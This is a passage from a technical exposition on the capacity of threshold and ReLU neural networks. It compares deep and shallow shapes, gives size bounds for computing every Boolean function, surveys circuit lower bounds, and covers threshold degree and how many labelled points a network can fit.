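For example, a network with 100 inputs, one output and about a million connections can have one hidden layer of 9,901 neurons or 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The upper bound on capacity is about 100 million bits in both cases. Multiplexing gives a lower bound of about 69 million bits for the shallow network, while the simplified stack of copying and computing neurons gives only about 8.8 million for the deep one. The formula ignores constant factors, so it can't show whether the true capacities differ this much.

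The number of inputs has to stay fixed in this comparison, because otherwise the best use of W connections would be a single neuron with W inputs, which has a capacity of about W² bits.

### A fixed number of neurons

Now suppose that the total number of neurons N = n1 + ... + nL is fixed, counting the inputs as neurons. Baldi and Vershynin show that moving all the neurons from layer 3 onwards into the input layer never lowers the value of the formula. For three layers of n, m and p neurons, the formula gives at most

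(n² + n·p)·m,

because min(n, m) ≤ n. After the move, it gives (n + p)²·m, which is at least (n² + 2n·p)·m. A similar calculation works for more layers.

The best network therefore has only an input layer of n neurons and an output layer of N − n neurons. Its capacity is about n²·(N − n) bits, which is largest when n = 2N/3. The best shape is A(2N/3, N/3), with a capacity of about

(2N/3)²·(N/3) = 4N³/27.

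Baldi and Vershynin give 4N³/9, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the shape. Zuev's theorem on single neurons implies that this network reaches 4N³/27 to leading order, so for large N no other shape can do noticeably better.

| Network with 900 neurons in total | Value of the formula (million bits) |
|---|---|
| A(600, 300) | 108 |
| A(450, 450) | 91 |
| A(300, 300, 300) | 54 |
| Nine layers of 100 neurons | 8 |

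For L equal layers, the formula gives (L − 1)·(N/L)³, or roughly N³/L². Much of the fall in capacity comes from having fewer inputs, since A(600, 300) computes 300 output bits from 600 input bits, while the nine-layer network computes 100 from 100.

In most applications, the data determine the number of inputs. If n1 is fixed, the capacity is at most n1·W, so the problem is to fit as many connections as possible between N neurons. Every connection joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. If the odd layers have a neurons in total and the even layers have b, then W ≤ a·b, and since a + b = N, this is at most N²/4. Hence

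C(n1, ..., nL) ≤ n1·N²/4.

When n1 is at most N/2, the network A(n1, N/2, N/2 − n1) has exactly N²/4 connections, and its hidden layer is no narrower than its input. It therefore reaches the bound up to a constant factor if log N is small compared with n1. When n1 is larger than N/2, the best choice is to make all the remaining neurons outputs, which gives about n1²·(N − n1) bits.

Baldi and Vershynin summarise these results by saying that shallow networks compute more functions than deep ones. But if the network must have a single output, the best shape usually has two hidden layers, and it can compute far more functions than a network with one hidden layer. The table compares three networks, each with 2,000 neurons, including 100 inputs and one output.

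| Hidden layers | Widths | Connections | Capacity (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,899 | 191,799 | 14.2 to 19.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 and 899 | 999,899 | 35.7 to 100 |
| 19 | 18 layers of 100, one of 99 | 189,999 | 1.8 to 19.0 |

The lower figures come from multiplexing, enrichment with 15 blocks of six bits, and the simplified stack. The lower figure for the network with two hidden layers exceeds the upper figures for the other two networks, which proves that it computes more functions than either of them. It has about five times as many connections as either, because most of its neurons are in two large neighbouring layers. Each hidden neuron has only 100 inputs and one outgoing connection in the network with one hidden layer, and about 100 incoming and 100 outgoing connections in the network with 19.

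At the other extreme, Baldi and Vershynin find that among networks with one output and a given number of neurons or connections, the deepest, A(n1, 1, ..., 1), has the smallest capacity. Each of its hidden layers is a single neuron, so it computes only the threshold functions of its inputs. But A(n1, 1, m, 1) computes the same functions for any m, so the capacity is small because of the one-neuron bottleneck, not the depth.

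### The size needed to compute every function

A network that can compute every Boolean function of n bits needs a capacity of 2^n bits, so the same bounds limit how small it can be.

With one hidden layer of m neurons, the upper bound on capacity is n²m + n·m bits when m is at least n. To compute every Boolean function of n inputs, the network therefore needs at least 2^n/(n² + n) hidden neurons, or about 2^n/n². For 20 inputs, this minimum is 2,497. Using the unrounded region bound raises it to about 3,000.

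For any number of layers, the bound n·N²/4 has to reach 2^n, so

N ≥ 2·(2^n/n)^(1/2).

For 20 inputs, this gives 458 neurons, including the inputs. Baum and Haussler's older bound gives a minimum of 520, not counting the inputs. It is better here because each neuron in a network this large has so many parameters that the bound's logarithmic term is strongly negative.

Some networks have connections that skip layers, so a neuron can receive signals directly from the inputs and all earlier neurons. This allows about twice as many connections between the same neurons and lowers the minimum number of neurons for 20 inputs to 371. For large n, Baum and Haussler's bound requires about 2·(2^n/n)^(1/2) neurons with such connections and about 2.8·(2^n/n)^(1/2) without them.

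Depth can reduce the number of neurons from order 2^n/n² to order (2^n/n)^(1/2). It can't reduce the number of connections as much, because each connection contributes at most n bits at any depth. The network therefore needs at least 2^n/n connections, or about 52,000 for 20 inputs.

### Networks that compute every function

Enrichment and multiplexing give a simple network that comes close to the lower bound for any depth. Half of the inputs form the selector, and the other half form a single enriched block with 2^(n/2) detectors. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has its own selector pattern. When the selector inputs match this pattern, exactly one detector is on, and the weight from that detector sets the neuron's output to the target function's value.

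For 20 inputs, this network is A(20, 1034, 1024, 1), with 2,059 neurons besides the inputs. A counting argument shows that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2,497. The gap is much larger for 30 inputs, where the construction uses 65,552 neurons and a network with one hidden layer needs more than 1.1 million.

In general, the construction has about 2·2^(n/2) neurons, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √n because each weight from a detector to the second hidden layer stores only one bit of the target function's table. To remove the extra factor, a typical weight would have to store a number of bits proportional to n.

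In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (1994), Maass stored many bits in each weight, using methods that Nechiporuk (1964) and Lupanov (1972) developed for constructing networks of threshold neurons. Suppose that a table has M rows and M columns, and that each entry is a string of log2 M bits. If no string occurs twice in a column, the network can use one weight per string to store the row in which it occurs. Each weight is a whole number from 1 to M, so it holds log2 M bits. Two neurons compare the weight with the row number in the input, one testing "at least" and the other "at most", and both output 1 only if the numbers are equal. An arbitrary table may have repeated strings in a column, so Maass writes its upper and lower halves each as the bitwise XOR of two tables without such repetitions.

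Maass's network receives the column number as M bits with a single 1, but an additional layer of detectors can produce these bits from an ordinary binary number. The result is a layered network with three hidden layers, no skipping connections and about 9M neurons. It can compute every function of

n = 2·log2 M + log2 log2 M

bits. For large n of this form, it has about 12.7·(2^n/n)^(1/2) neurons, which is within a factor of five of the lower bound for layered networks. The lower bound therefore has the right order of growth, and three hidden layers are enough to reach it.

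Because of its larger constant, this network needs more neurons than the simple construction when there are few inputs. With 36 inputs, it needs about 590,000 neurons, compared with 524,000 for the simple construction. With 69 inputs, it needs fewer, about 39 billion compared with 52 billion.

### Why almost every function is hard

These lower bounds apply to almost all functions as well as to the hardest one. If a network's capacity is 100 bits short of 2^n, the network can compute at most one in 2^100 of the Boolean functions of n bits. With 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the capacity is at most 420,000 bits, while a function's truth table has 1,048,576 bits. If each entry in the table is chosen by a coin toss, the probability that the network can compute the function is at most 1 in 2^628,576.

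But counting only compares the total number of functions with the number the network can compute, so it doesn't identify any particular hard function. Proving that a given function is hard requires showing that no choice of weights computes it. In principle, a computer could list every function the network computes and pick the first one missing from the list, but even for 20 inputs, the number of functions to search could have more than 100,000 digits.

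Researchers in circuit complexity therefore look for explicit functions, meaning functions that a reasonably efficient algorithm can compute. They count depth in layers of neurons after the input, so a network with one hidden layer has depth two. The best bounds for explicit functions are far below those for random ones:

| Function of n bits | Network | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every function | One hidden layer | at least about 2^n/n² |
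| Almost every function | Any depth, layered | at least about 2.8·(2^n/n)^(1/2) |
| Andreev's function | One hidden layer | at least order n^1.5/(log n)³ |
| Parity | One hidden layer | at least (n/2)^(1/2) |
| Inner product modulo 2 | Any depth | at least order n |

The inner product function takes two strings and gives the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1.

### From a random function to an explicit one

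In *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, Kane and Williams (2015) turned the counting argument into a bound for Andreev's function, which is defined explicitly. Half of the function's n input bits form a table with 2^k entries. The other half form k equal groups. The parity of each group gives one bit of an address, and the function outputs the table entry at that address. With 32 inputs, for example, there are 16 table entries and four groups of four bits.

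The proof has three steps:

1. *Choose a hard table.* The table can contain any function of k bits. By counting, some function of k bits needs about 2^k/k² neurons at depth two, which is of order n/(log n)². Fix the table to be this function.
2. *Fix most of the remaining inputs at random.* Leave just one bit free in each group. The parity of a group then equals its free bit or the negation of that bit, so the network still has to compute the hard function of k bits, apart from negated inputs.
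3. *Count the neurons that still matter.* Once the other inputs have random values, most hidden neurons output a constant. Their weighted sums are usually so far above or below zero that the k free bits can't change the sign. Kane and Williams prove that each neuron avoids this fate with a probability of at most order k/√n.

If the original network has s hidden neurons, about s·k/√n of them remain. This number must be at least n/(log n)², up to a constant factor, so s is at least of order n^1.5/(log n)³. Kane and Williams use a similar argument to show that the network needs about n^2.5 connections, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds hold even if the network only has to be right on 51% of the inputs.

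Andreev's function also shows an advantage of depth. Kane and Williams compute it with order n neurons at depth three, while the best depth-two construction they give uses order n³/log n.

### Parity and deeper networks

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, proved lower bounds for parity at every fixed depth. They also fix some of the inputs, but choose the values to suit the network. If the first layer has F neurons, it is possible to make all of them constant while leaving at least n/(F² + 1) of the inputs free, rounded down. The next layer then depends directly on the free inputs, and the argument can start again there. Parity never becomes constant while an input is free, so the network must have enough neurons to prevent the process from reaching the output too soon. At depth d, it needs at least

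(n/2)^(1/(2(d−1)))

neurons. For 1,000 inputs, this is 23 neurons at depth two and five at depth three.

The usual depth-two network for parity has one hidden neuron for each k from 1 to n, which outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1. The output neuron alternately adds and subtracts these outputs. For 1,000 inputs, this network has 1,000 hidden neurons. A network that only needs to be right on 99% of the inputs can be much smaller, because a random string of 1,000 bits nearly always has between 459 and 541 ones, and 82 hidden neurons can distinguish these counts. Kane and Williams prove that order √n neurons are necessary and sufficient for such an approximation.

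Impagliazzo and his co-authors also show that computing parity at any fixed depth d takes at least n^(1 + c/θ^d) connections, where c is a positive constant and θ = 1 + √2. This bound is more than linear at every fixed depth, but its exponent approaches 1 very quickly as d increases. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that this value of θ has remained the best known for decades.

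*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that, at depth two, some function needs n^(2.5−ε) neurons for any fixed ε > 0. This is the first improvement in about ten years on the earlier bound of n^(2−ε). The proof follows a method due to Ryan Williams, which uses a faster algorithm for analysing networks to obtain a function that small networks can't compute. The algorithm in this case estimates how often a combination of two such networks outputs 1, slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs.

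The function is explicit only in a weak sense, because computing it may take exponential time and an oracle that instantly answers questions in the class NP, such as whether a logical formula has a solution. Andreev's function takes only linear time. For functions explicit only in this weak sense, *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) raised the lower bound on the number of connections to order n³/(log n)^12. The bound holds for every sufficiently large n, even for networks that are correct on only slightly more than half of the inputs.

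At depth three, the best lower bound for an explicit function is still of order n^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. Kane and Williams proved it for a variant of Andreev's function, and it holds only for networks with weights of moderate size. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) confirms that nobody has proved more than a polynomial bound at this depth. Kane and Williams explain why even small improvements are difficult at greater depths. A result of Eric Allender and Michal Koucký implies that a bound of n^1.1 neurons at every fixed depth, for a suitable function, would already separate two major complexity classes.

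Progress on circuits of AND and OR gates doesn't settle the question either. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), an OpenAI paper broke a four-decade-old barrier at depth three by giving an explicit function that requires circuits whose size has an exponent growing faster than √n. But this kind of lower bound need not hold for threshold networks, because a single threshold neuron can compute majority, which those circuits cannot compute at fixed depth and polynomial size.

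### Does depth regularise a network?

Baldi and Vershynin use their results on shape to help explain why deep networks often avoid overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Anything that discourages overfitting is called regularisation. Deep networks often generalise well even when they have more weights than training examples, and researchers attribute part of this to the training algorithm. Baldi and Vershynin propose a second cause, structural regularisation, which would work with any algorithm. In their view, a deep network computes fewer functions than a shallow one of the same size, but these functions are "smoother and more sophisticated".

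In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that a network with two hidden layers of moderate size can compute, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot unless the layer is exponentially wide. Their result concerns real-valued inputs. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) later proved an exponential gap even for a function with a bounded slope on a ball of radius 1. A network with one hidden layer needs either exponential width or exponentially large weights to approximate that function.

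Baldi and Vershynin also give a geometric picture for real inputs. Each neuron in the first hidden layer cuts the input space along a hyperplane, and the network's output is constant on each resulting region. Later layers determine which regions get a 1 but can't add new cuts.

With two real inputs, 100 neurons in the first hidden layer divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, which can be labelled in at most 2^5,051 ways. For a given division into regions, a single output neuron can produce at most about 2^1,230 of these labellings. Further hidden layers can produce more. A deep network usually has a narrower first hidden layer than a shallow one with the same number of parameters, so it divides the space into fewer regions but can label them in more complicated ways.

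This depends on the input dimension. With a single real input, the cuts are points on a line, and one hidden layer of m neurons computes every function with at most m jumps between 0 and 1, so adding more layers doesn't let the network compute any more functions.

The counting part of the claim holds in some comparisons and fails in others. Of the three networks with 2,000 neurons, the one with two hidden layers computes more functions than those with one or 19. Depth reduces the count when it comes with narrow layers or fewer connections.

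Even where depth reduces the number of computable functions, the reduction is too small to explain good generalisation from few examples. Each term of the capacity formula is at least as large as the number of connections it covers, so the capacity is at least W bits up to a constant factor, where W is the number of weights. Baldi and Vershynin want to explain cases with fewer training examples than weights, but a guarantee based only on counting needs more examples than those cases provide.

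A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs still agrees with K random examples with probability 0.9^K. A network with capacity C may compute nearly 2^C such functions, so by adding up these probabilities we can rule them all out only when K exceeds about 6.6·C. The network with 19 hidden layers has a capacity of at least 1.8 million bits, so it would need about 12 million examples for this guarantee, although it has only 190,000 connections.

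A count also gives useful and useless functions the same weight. The functions used to prove the lower bounds for deep networks are neither smooth nor obviously interesting, because their selector bits switch between threshold functions that can be unrelated.

Parity is a clear exception to the idea that depth favours smooth functions. No Boolean function is less smooth, since parity changes whenever a single input bit changes, yet greater depth reduces the number of neurons needed to compute it. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* reviews results that, with weights of polynomial size, parity of n inputs needs on the order of d·n^(1/(d−1)) neurons at depth d. For 1,000 inputs, this expression falls from 2,000 at depth two to 40 at depth four.

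The results of Eldan and Shamir and their successors are better evidence that depth gives access to useful functions, because they identify particular functions that shallow networks provably can't approximate efficiently. But they don't show that most functions a deep network can compute are like this, or that training finds the ones that are. Two networks with the same capacity can generalise very differently if training leads one to simple functions and the other to arbitrary ones.

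## Other kinds of weights and neurons

The capacity formula applies to networks whose weights can be any real number and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, and most networks in use have neurons with continuous outputs. Restricting the weights lowers the capacity, sometimes drastically, and allowing continuous outputs can raise it.

### Weights with few bits

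If each of a network's P parameters takes b bits, the parameters have 2^(bP) possible settings. The capacity is therefore at most bP bits, whatever the architecture or type of neuron. For example, A(1000, 1000, 1000, 1) has about two million parameters, so with 16 bits each its capacity is at most 32 million bits. With unlimited precision, multiplexing alone brings its capacity to at least 970 million bits.

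The most extreme restriction is to weights of −1 and 1. For a single neuron with no bias, an odd number n of inputs and input values of −1 and 1, Baldi and Vershynin prove that all 2^n choices of weights give different functions, so the capacity is exactly n bits. Any two neurons with different weights disagree on some input. Where their weights agree, the input values can be chosen so that the contributions cancel, leaving 0 or 1. Where their weights differ, the values can be chosen so that every contribution is 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. The contributions from the differing weights outweigh what is left from the others, because if 1 is left, the number of differing weights is even and so at least 2. The two neurons' sums therefore have opposite signs.

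A free bias adds about log2 n bits. The neuron then fires when at least k of its n inputs have their preferred values, which gives n·2^n functions plus the two constants. For nine inputs, that is 4,610 functions, or 12.2 bits, compared with 57.0 bits for real weights.

### Positive weights

Some models of the brain use excitatory neurons, whose incoming weights are all positive. Such a neuron never switches from 1 to 0 when one of its inputs rises from 0 to 1. With two inputs, it can compute six of the 14 threshold functions: the two constants, x1, x2, AND and OR.

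For larger n, requiring positive weights lowers a neuron's capacity by at most n bits. Swapping 0 and 1 in every input that has a negative weight turns any neuron into one with positive weights. There are 2^n ways to choose which inputs to swap, so neurons with positive weights compute at least T(n)/2^n functions, where T(n) is the number of threshold functions of n bits. Their capacity is therefore still n²(1 + o(1)).

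For neurons without a bias, dividing by 2^n gives only a lower bound, not the equality that Baldi and Vershynin state, because weights with different signs can give the same function. For example, a neuron can copy x1 whether its weight for x2 is slightly positive or slightly negative.

In 2019, Baldi and Vershynin wrote that nobody had studied networks of several layers with weights of −1 and 1, or with positive weights. For positive weights and one hidden layer, the capacity follows from a small change to multiplexing that is not in their paper. The selector patterns all have the same number of 1s, and each hidden neuron computes its function only when all the selector bits that are 1 in its pattern are on. No pattern contains another, so each pattern switches on just one hidden neuron, and the network needs no negative weights. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the selector takes 13 bits instead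 of ten. The capacity of A(n, m, 1) is therefore still n²m(1 + o(1)) when log2 m is small compared with n. But no network with only positive weights can compute XOR, however many layers it has, because raising an input can never lower the network's output.

### How large integer weights must be

Integer weights are enough for every threshold function on the cube, but they may have to be very large. Consider a neuron that tests whether one k-bit number is at least as large as another. It can compare 2^i with 2^i − 1 correctly in both orders only if the two weights for digit i are together larger in size than all the weights for lower digits combined. If the weights are integers, the two for the leading digit must therefore have a combined size of at least 2^(k−1).

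Saburo Muroga found an upper bound that covers every threshold function, and Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, sketch the argument. In a version with input values of −1 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. Require the weighted sum plus bias to be at least 1 wherever the function is 1, and at most −1 everywhere else. These 2^n conditions define a region with flat sides in the space of the n+1 parameters.
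2. At a corner of this region, n+1 of the conditions hold exactly. The parameters there solve n+1 linear equations whose coefficients are all −1 or 1.
3. Cramer's rule writes each parameter as a ratio of two determinants, with the same denominator for all of them. Multiplying by the size of this denominator makes every parameter an integer and doesn't change the function.

These determinants are at most (n+1)^((n+1)/2) in size. They all share a factor of 2^n, and dividing it out leaves integer weights of size at most (n+1)^((n+1)/2)/2^n. Baldi and Vershynin give the bound as n^(n/2 + o(n)), and credit the proof that it is tight to Johan Håstad and to Noga Alon and Van Vu. In the worst case, a weight needs about (n/2)·log2 n bits.

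The number of threshold functions suggests a lower average precision. A single neuron's capacity divided by its n+1 parameters is only about n − log2 n bits per parameter. With 100 inputs, this is 94 bits, while Muroga's bound allows weights of 236 bits. Storing every parameter at that length would take about 24,000 bits, two and a half times the neuron's capacity. Most threshold functions may need much smaller weights than the worst ones do, but Baldi and Vershynin listed this as an open question in 2019.

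### Polynomial threshold neurons

A polynomial threshold neuron of degree d outputs 1 if a polynomial of degree at most d in its inputs is at least zero. With degree 2, one neuron can compute XOR, by testing whether

x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 − 0.5 ≥ 0.

A polynomial is a linear function of its monomials (the products of variables that appear in it). A polynomial neuron is therefore an ordinary neuron that reads these products instead of the original inputs. On the Boolean cube, squaring a bit does not change it, so only products of different inputs matter. Including the constant term, their number is

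M = binom(n, 0) + binom(n, 1) + ... + binom(n, d).

The region bound now applies to 2^n hyperplanes in M dimensions and gives at most n·M bits. Baldi and Vershynin proved that this is the right leading term. For fixed d, the capacity is

n^(d+1)/d!·(1 + o(1)),

or about n bits per coefficient. The best earlier lower bound, which Michael Saks proved in 1993, was too small by a factor of about d+1.

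| Degree d, with 100 inputs | Coefficients M | Saks's lower bound (bits) | n^(d+1)/d! (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 4,950 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 161,700 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3,921,225 | about 16,700,000 |

The proof follows Zuev's approach to ordinary neurons but replaces each input with the vector of its monomial values. As before, it is enough to show that slightly fewer than M of these vectors, chosen at random, rarely span the vector of any other input. This is harder for monomial vectors because their coordinates are not independent. For example, x1 and x2 determine x1·x2.

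Suppose some combination of the selected vectors equals the vector of another input u. This gives one equation for each monomial, and Baldi and Vershynin use two groups of these equations. One group comes from the monomials in the first n0 inputs. A theorem about error-correcting codes by Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Shpilka and Avi Wigderson implies that the selected vectors are almost always linearly independent on these monomials alone. For any given u, this group of equations therefore determines the coefficients of the combination.

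The other group has one equation for each of the remaining n − n0 inputs. Each equation requires a sum ±a1 ± a2 ± ..., with fixed coefficients and random signs, to equal a given value. When many coefficients are nonzero, the classical Littlewood–Offord lemma bounds the probability of this by a negative power of n. If n − n0 is a large enough multiple of n/log n, all these equations hold together with probability at most 4^(−n), small enough for a union bound over all 2^n choices of u. The case of few nonzero coefficients needs a similar but separate argument.

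Multiplexing also works for polynomial neurons. For a network A(n, m, 1) of such neurons, Baldi and Vershynin get a lower bound of m·n^(d+1)/d!·(1 + o(1)) bits when log2 m is small compared with n. The upper bound also includes a term for the output neuron, which may have far more coefficients than the hidden neurons. For degree 2, this term is negligible as long as m is much smaller than n². For wider hidden layers, the two bounds no longer agree to leading order.

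### The degree that most functions need

The threshold degree of a Boolean function is the lowest degree at which a polynomial threshold neuron can compute it. It is 2 for XOR and n for the parity of n bits.

Most functions need a high degree. By the region bound, the share of all Boolean functions that a neuron with M coefficients can compute is at most the probability that 2^n − 1 coin tosses give fewer than M heads. With 20 inputs and degree 9, M is 431,910. The tosses give about 524,288 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 512, so 431,910 heads is 180 standard deviations below the average. With degree 10, M rises to 616,666, and the bound no longer excludes anything. The number of coefficients reaches half the number of corners at about degree n/2, which matches Cover's rule of two points per weight. Martin Anthony and Noga Alon independently used this counting argument in the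 1990s to show that almost every function has a threshold degree of at least n/2, rounded down.

The upper bound on the degree is harder to prove because the monomial vectors are not in general position. Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio proved that a degree of n/2 plus a term of order (n·log n)^(1/2) is enough for almost every function. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, October 2026) removed the extra term. If n is even, almost every Boolean function has threshold degree exactly n/2, as James Aspnes and three co-authors conjectured in 1991. The share of exceptions is at most e^(−c·2^(n/2)/n) for some constant c > 0 and large n.

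Anthony starts from an exact formula for the number of regions. If we pick each corner of the cube with probability 1/2, the share of functions that degree d cannot compute is at most twice the probability that the monomial vectors of the chosen corners are linearly dependent. Vectors that are dependent over the real numbers are also dependent modulo 2, where the problem becomes whether a codeword of a Reed–Muller code, a classical error-correcting code, can be recovered after each of its bits is erased with probability 1/2. At the relevant degree, slightly fewer than half of the bits in a codeword carry independent information, and Anthony proves that recovery almost always succeeds. Claude and ChatGPT helped develop the step of the proof that extends an older inequality to very small probabilities.

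If n is odd, almost every function has threshold degree (n−1)/2 or (n+1)/2. A counting argument shows that at most half of all functions have degree (n−1)/2 or less. It is still unknown whether the functions split evenly between the two degrees as n grows.

### Shared weights and feedback

In a convolutional layer, many neurons apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to different patches of an image. Because the filter determines the whole layer, Baldi and Vershynin calculate that a layer of threshold neurons with one r×r filter has a capacity of r⁴(1 + o(1)) bits, regardless of the image's size. For a 3×3 filter on black-and-white images, the exact number of threshold functions of nine inputs gives a capacity of 57.0 bits, so 64 such filters have a capacity of about 3,650 bits.

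A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back as inputs. Suppose that each of n threshold neurons receives all n outputs, and that two weight settings count as the same only if they produce the same sequence of states from every starting state. If all neurons update at once, the first step from every starting state determines which function each neuron computes. The capacity is therefore n·C(n, 1), or n³(1 + o(1)), as Baldi and Vershynin show. It could be smaller if settings were compared only by their final states.

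### ReLU neurons

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum plus bias if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. To count Boolean functions, we keep a threshold neuron at the output and use ReLUs only in the hidden layers.

A single ReLU has a capacity of exactly C(n, 1), the same as a threshold neuron. If the output neuron adds a bias to the ReLU's value and tests the sign, the result is either constant or a threshold function with a shifted bias. Baldi and Vershynin give C(n, 1) + n − 1, but the extra term comes from counting the shifted threshold functions twice. Their leading term, n², is correct.

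With one hidden layer of m ReLUs, multiplexing works as before, because the output neuron only needs to check whether any hidden neuron has a positive output. This gives at least n²m(1 + o(1)) bits when log2 m is small compared with n. An upper bound follows from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, who limit the number of ways in which a ReLU network can label a given set of inputs. For a network with n1 inputs, P parameters and D layers of neurons, applying their bound to the whole cube gives a capacity of at most

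H·P·(n1 + log2(4e·D)) bits,

provided that 2^n1 is at least H·P. Here H is the average, over all parameters, of the number of layers from the parameter's own layer to the output. For one hidden layer this comes to about 2n²m, so ReLUs can at most double the leading term.

The factor H arises because a ReLU's output varies continuously with its weights, so a decision in a later layer can depend on the exact values of all earlier weights. This doesn't happen with neurons whose output jumps between a few fixed levels, and for them the same theorem gives at most P·(n1 + log2(4e·p)) bits, where p is the number of jumps. This fits Baldi and Vershynin's suggestion that their formula may hold for all such neurons unless the number of levels is exponential.

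ReLU networks can also imitate threshold networks. If z is an integer, then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z < 0, so two ReLUs can replace one threshold neuron with integer weights. A ReLU network with hidden layers twice as wide can therefore compute every function that the threshold network can. Krishnan and Mossel point out that if no ReLU network of moderate width and precision can compute an explicit function at some depth, then no threshold network of polynomial size can compute it at a proportional depth. Proving that explicit functions are hard is therefore at least as difficult for ReLU networks as for threshold networks.

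They avoid this obstacle by requiring an exact real number as output. Each input is assigned a prime, and their function is the product of the square roots of the primes whose inputs are 1. A ReLU network of constant width can compute this function with n+1 layers, while a network with D layers of w neurons can compute it only if w^D is at least of order 2^n. The proof relies on the output being exact, since shallow threshold networks of polynomial size can compute the product to any polynomial number of digits.

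### Does the formula hold for deep ReLU networks?

Baldi and Vershynin conjectured that using ReLUs does not essentially change the capacity of multilayer networks. They also asked whether the capacity of ReLU networks might grow faster than linearly with depth, as their VC dimension does.

At moderate depth and without bottlenecks, the conjecture holds up to a factor of about the depth. For A(100, 100, 100, 1), the bound above gives 5.3 million bits with ReLUs, compared with 2.0 million for threshold neurons.

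With a bottleneck, however, a ReLU network can have a much larger capacity than the formula gives, as an example not in these papers shows. In A(100, 1, 1000, 1), threshold neurons can compute only the threshold functions of the inputs, about 9,500 bits. But a single ReLU can output x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x3 + ..., which is a different number for every input. The 1,000 ReLUs in the next layer can turn this number into a zigzag that crosses zero at any 1,000 chosen places. The output can therefore switch between 0 and 1 at any 1,000 places in the list of inputs ordered by this number, which gives more than 91,000 bits, compared with 12,000 from the capacity formula.

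The formula can also be too low when the bottleneck has more than one neuron. With layer widths n, n^(1/3), n² and 1, the same construction gives order n³ bits, while the formula gives order n^(8/3).

The formula also fails at great depth, although the VC dimension alone doesn't prove this. Bartlett and colleagues show that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and D layers lies between constant multiples of P·D·log(P/D) and P·D·log P. The VC dimension of threshold networks doesn't grow with depth in this way. Although the definition of VC dimension allows real-valued inputs, the points in the lower bound are bit strings, made of two blocks that each contain a single 1. The capacity is therefore at least as large as this bound. But the construction has nearly as many inputs as parameters, so n1·W is even larger, and the bound doesn't contradict the formula.

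*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) does contradict the capacity formula for ReLU networks. It proves that a ReLU network of width 12 and depth of order (N·log N)^(1/2) can fit any labels on N points that are not too close together, which includes any N corners of the cube (for N at least n). With n⁴ hidden layers of n neurons each, N can be of order n⁸/log n, so the capacity is at least that large, but the formula gives only about n⁷. These layers satisfy the capacity theorem's width condition once n is about 900, so the contradiction is not due to narrow layers. For layers of equal width, the capacity of ReLU networks can thus grow faster than linearly with depth.

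A ReLU network with order (n·2^n)^(1/2) parameters can compute every Boolean function of n bits, while a layered threshold network needs at least 2^n/n connections. The ReLU network maps the inputs to well-separated points on a line and divides them into groups. For each group, one weight with many digits stores all the positions and another stores all the labels. Later layers extract these digits a few at a time until a position matches the input, then output its label.

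This advantage depends on very precise weights. The total number of bits, b·P, must be at least 2^n, so the parameters need at least order (2^n/n)^(1/2) bits each on average. Vardi and colleagues also show that, with b bits per parameter, about N/b parameters can fit N points, up to logarithmic factors and for b up to √N. At 16 bits per parameter, a ReLU network's capacity is at most 16·P bits, like any other network's.

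## How many labelled points a network can fit

A network can compute very many functions and still be unable to fit certain labels on a few points. A single neuron with 30 inputs has a capacity of up to about 793 bits, but it cannot produce the XOR labels on the four corners of a square face of the cube. It can fit any labels on any three corners, because no line passes through three corners of a cube. Its memory capacity for arbitrary distinct corners is therefore 3.

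A threshold neuron with 30 inputs has VC dimension 31, the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way. The string of 30 zeros and the 30 strings with a single 1 form such a set. The bias decides the label of the first string, and each weight then decides the label of one other. No set of 32 points works, because *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that n+2 points in n dimensions are always affinely dependent. Such points can always be split into two groups that no hyperplane can separate, as with the two pairs of opposite corners of a square.

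### From functions to points

Let V be the largest number of corners of the cube on which a network with n inputs and one output can produce every labelling. Those V corners have 2^V labellings, and each requires a different function, so V is at most the capacity C.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a bound in the other direction. Write each function the network computes as a string of 2^n output bits, one for each corner. No V+1 positions in these strings show every combination of 0s and 1s. According to the lemma, there can then be at most

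binom(2^n, 0) + binom(2^n, 1) + ... + binom(2^n, V)

strings. This sum is at most (e·2^n/V)^V, which is less than 2^(nV) if V is at least 3. Taking logarithms gives C ≤ n·V, and therefore

C/n ≤ V ≤ C.

V can be at or near either end of this range. A(2, 2, 1) computes all 16 functions of two bits, so V = C = 4. For a single neuron with many inputs, C/n is close to n, and V is n+1.

If no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the capacity formula gives n·W, so the VC dimension V is at least of order W, provided the capacity theorem's width condition holds. The network A(100, 9901, 1) has about a million connections. Multiplexing gives it a capacity of at least 69 million bits, so V is at least 690,000.

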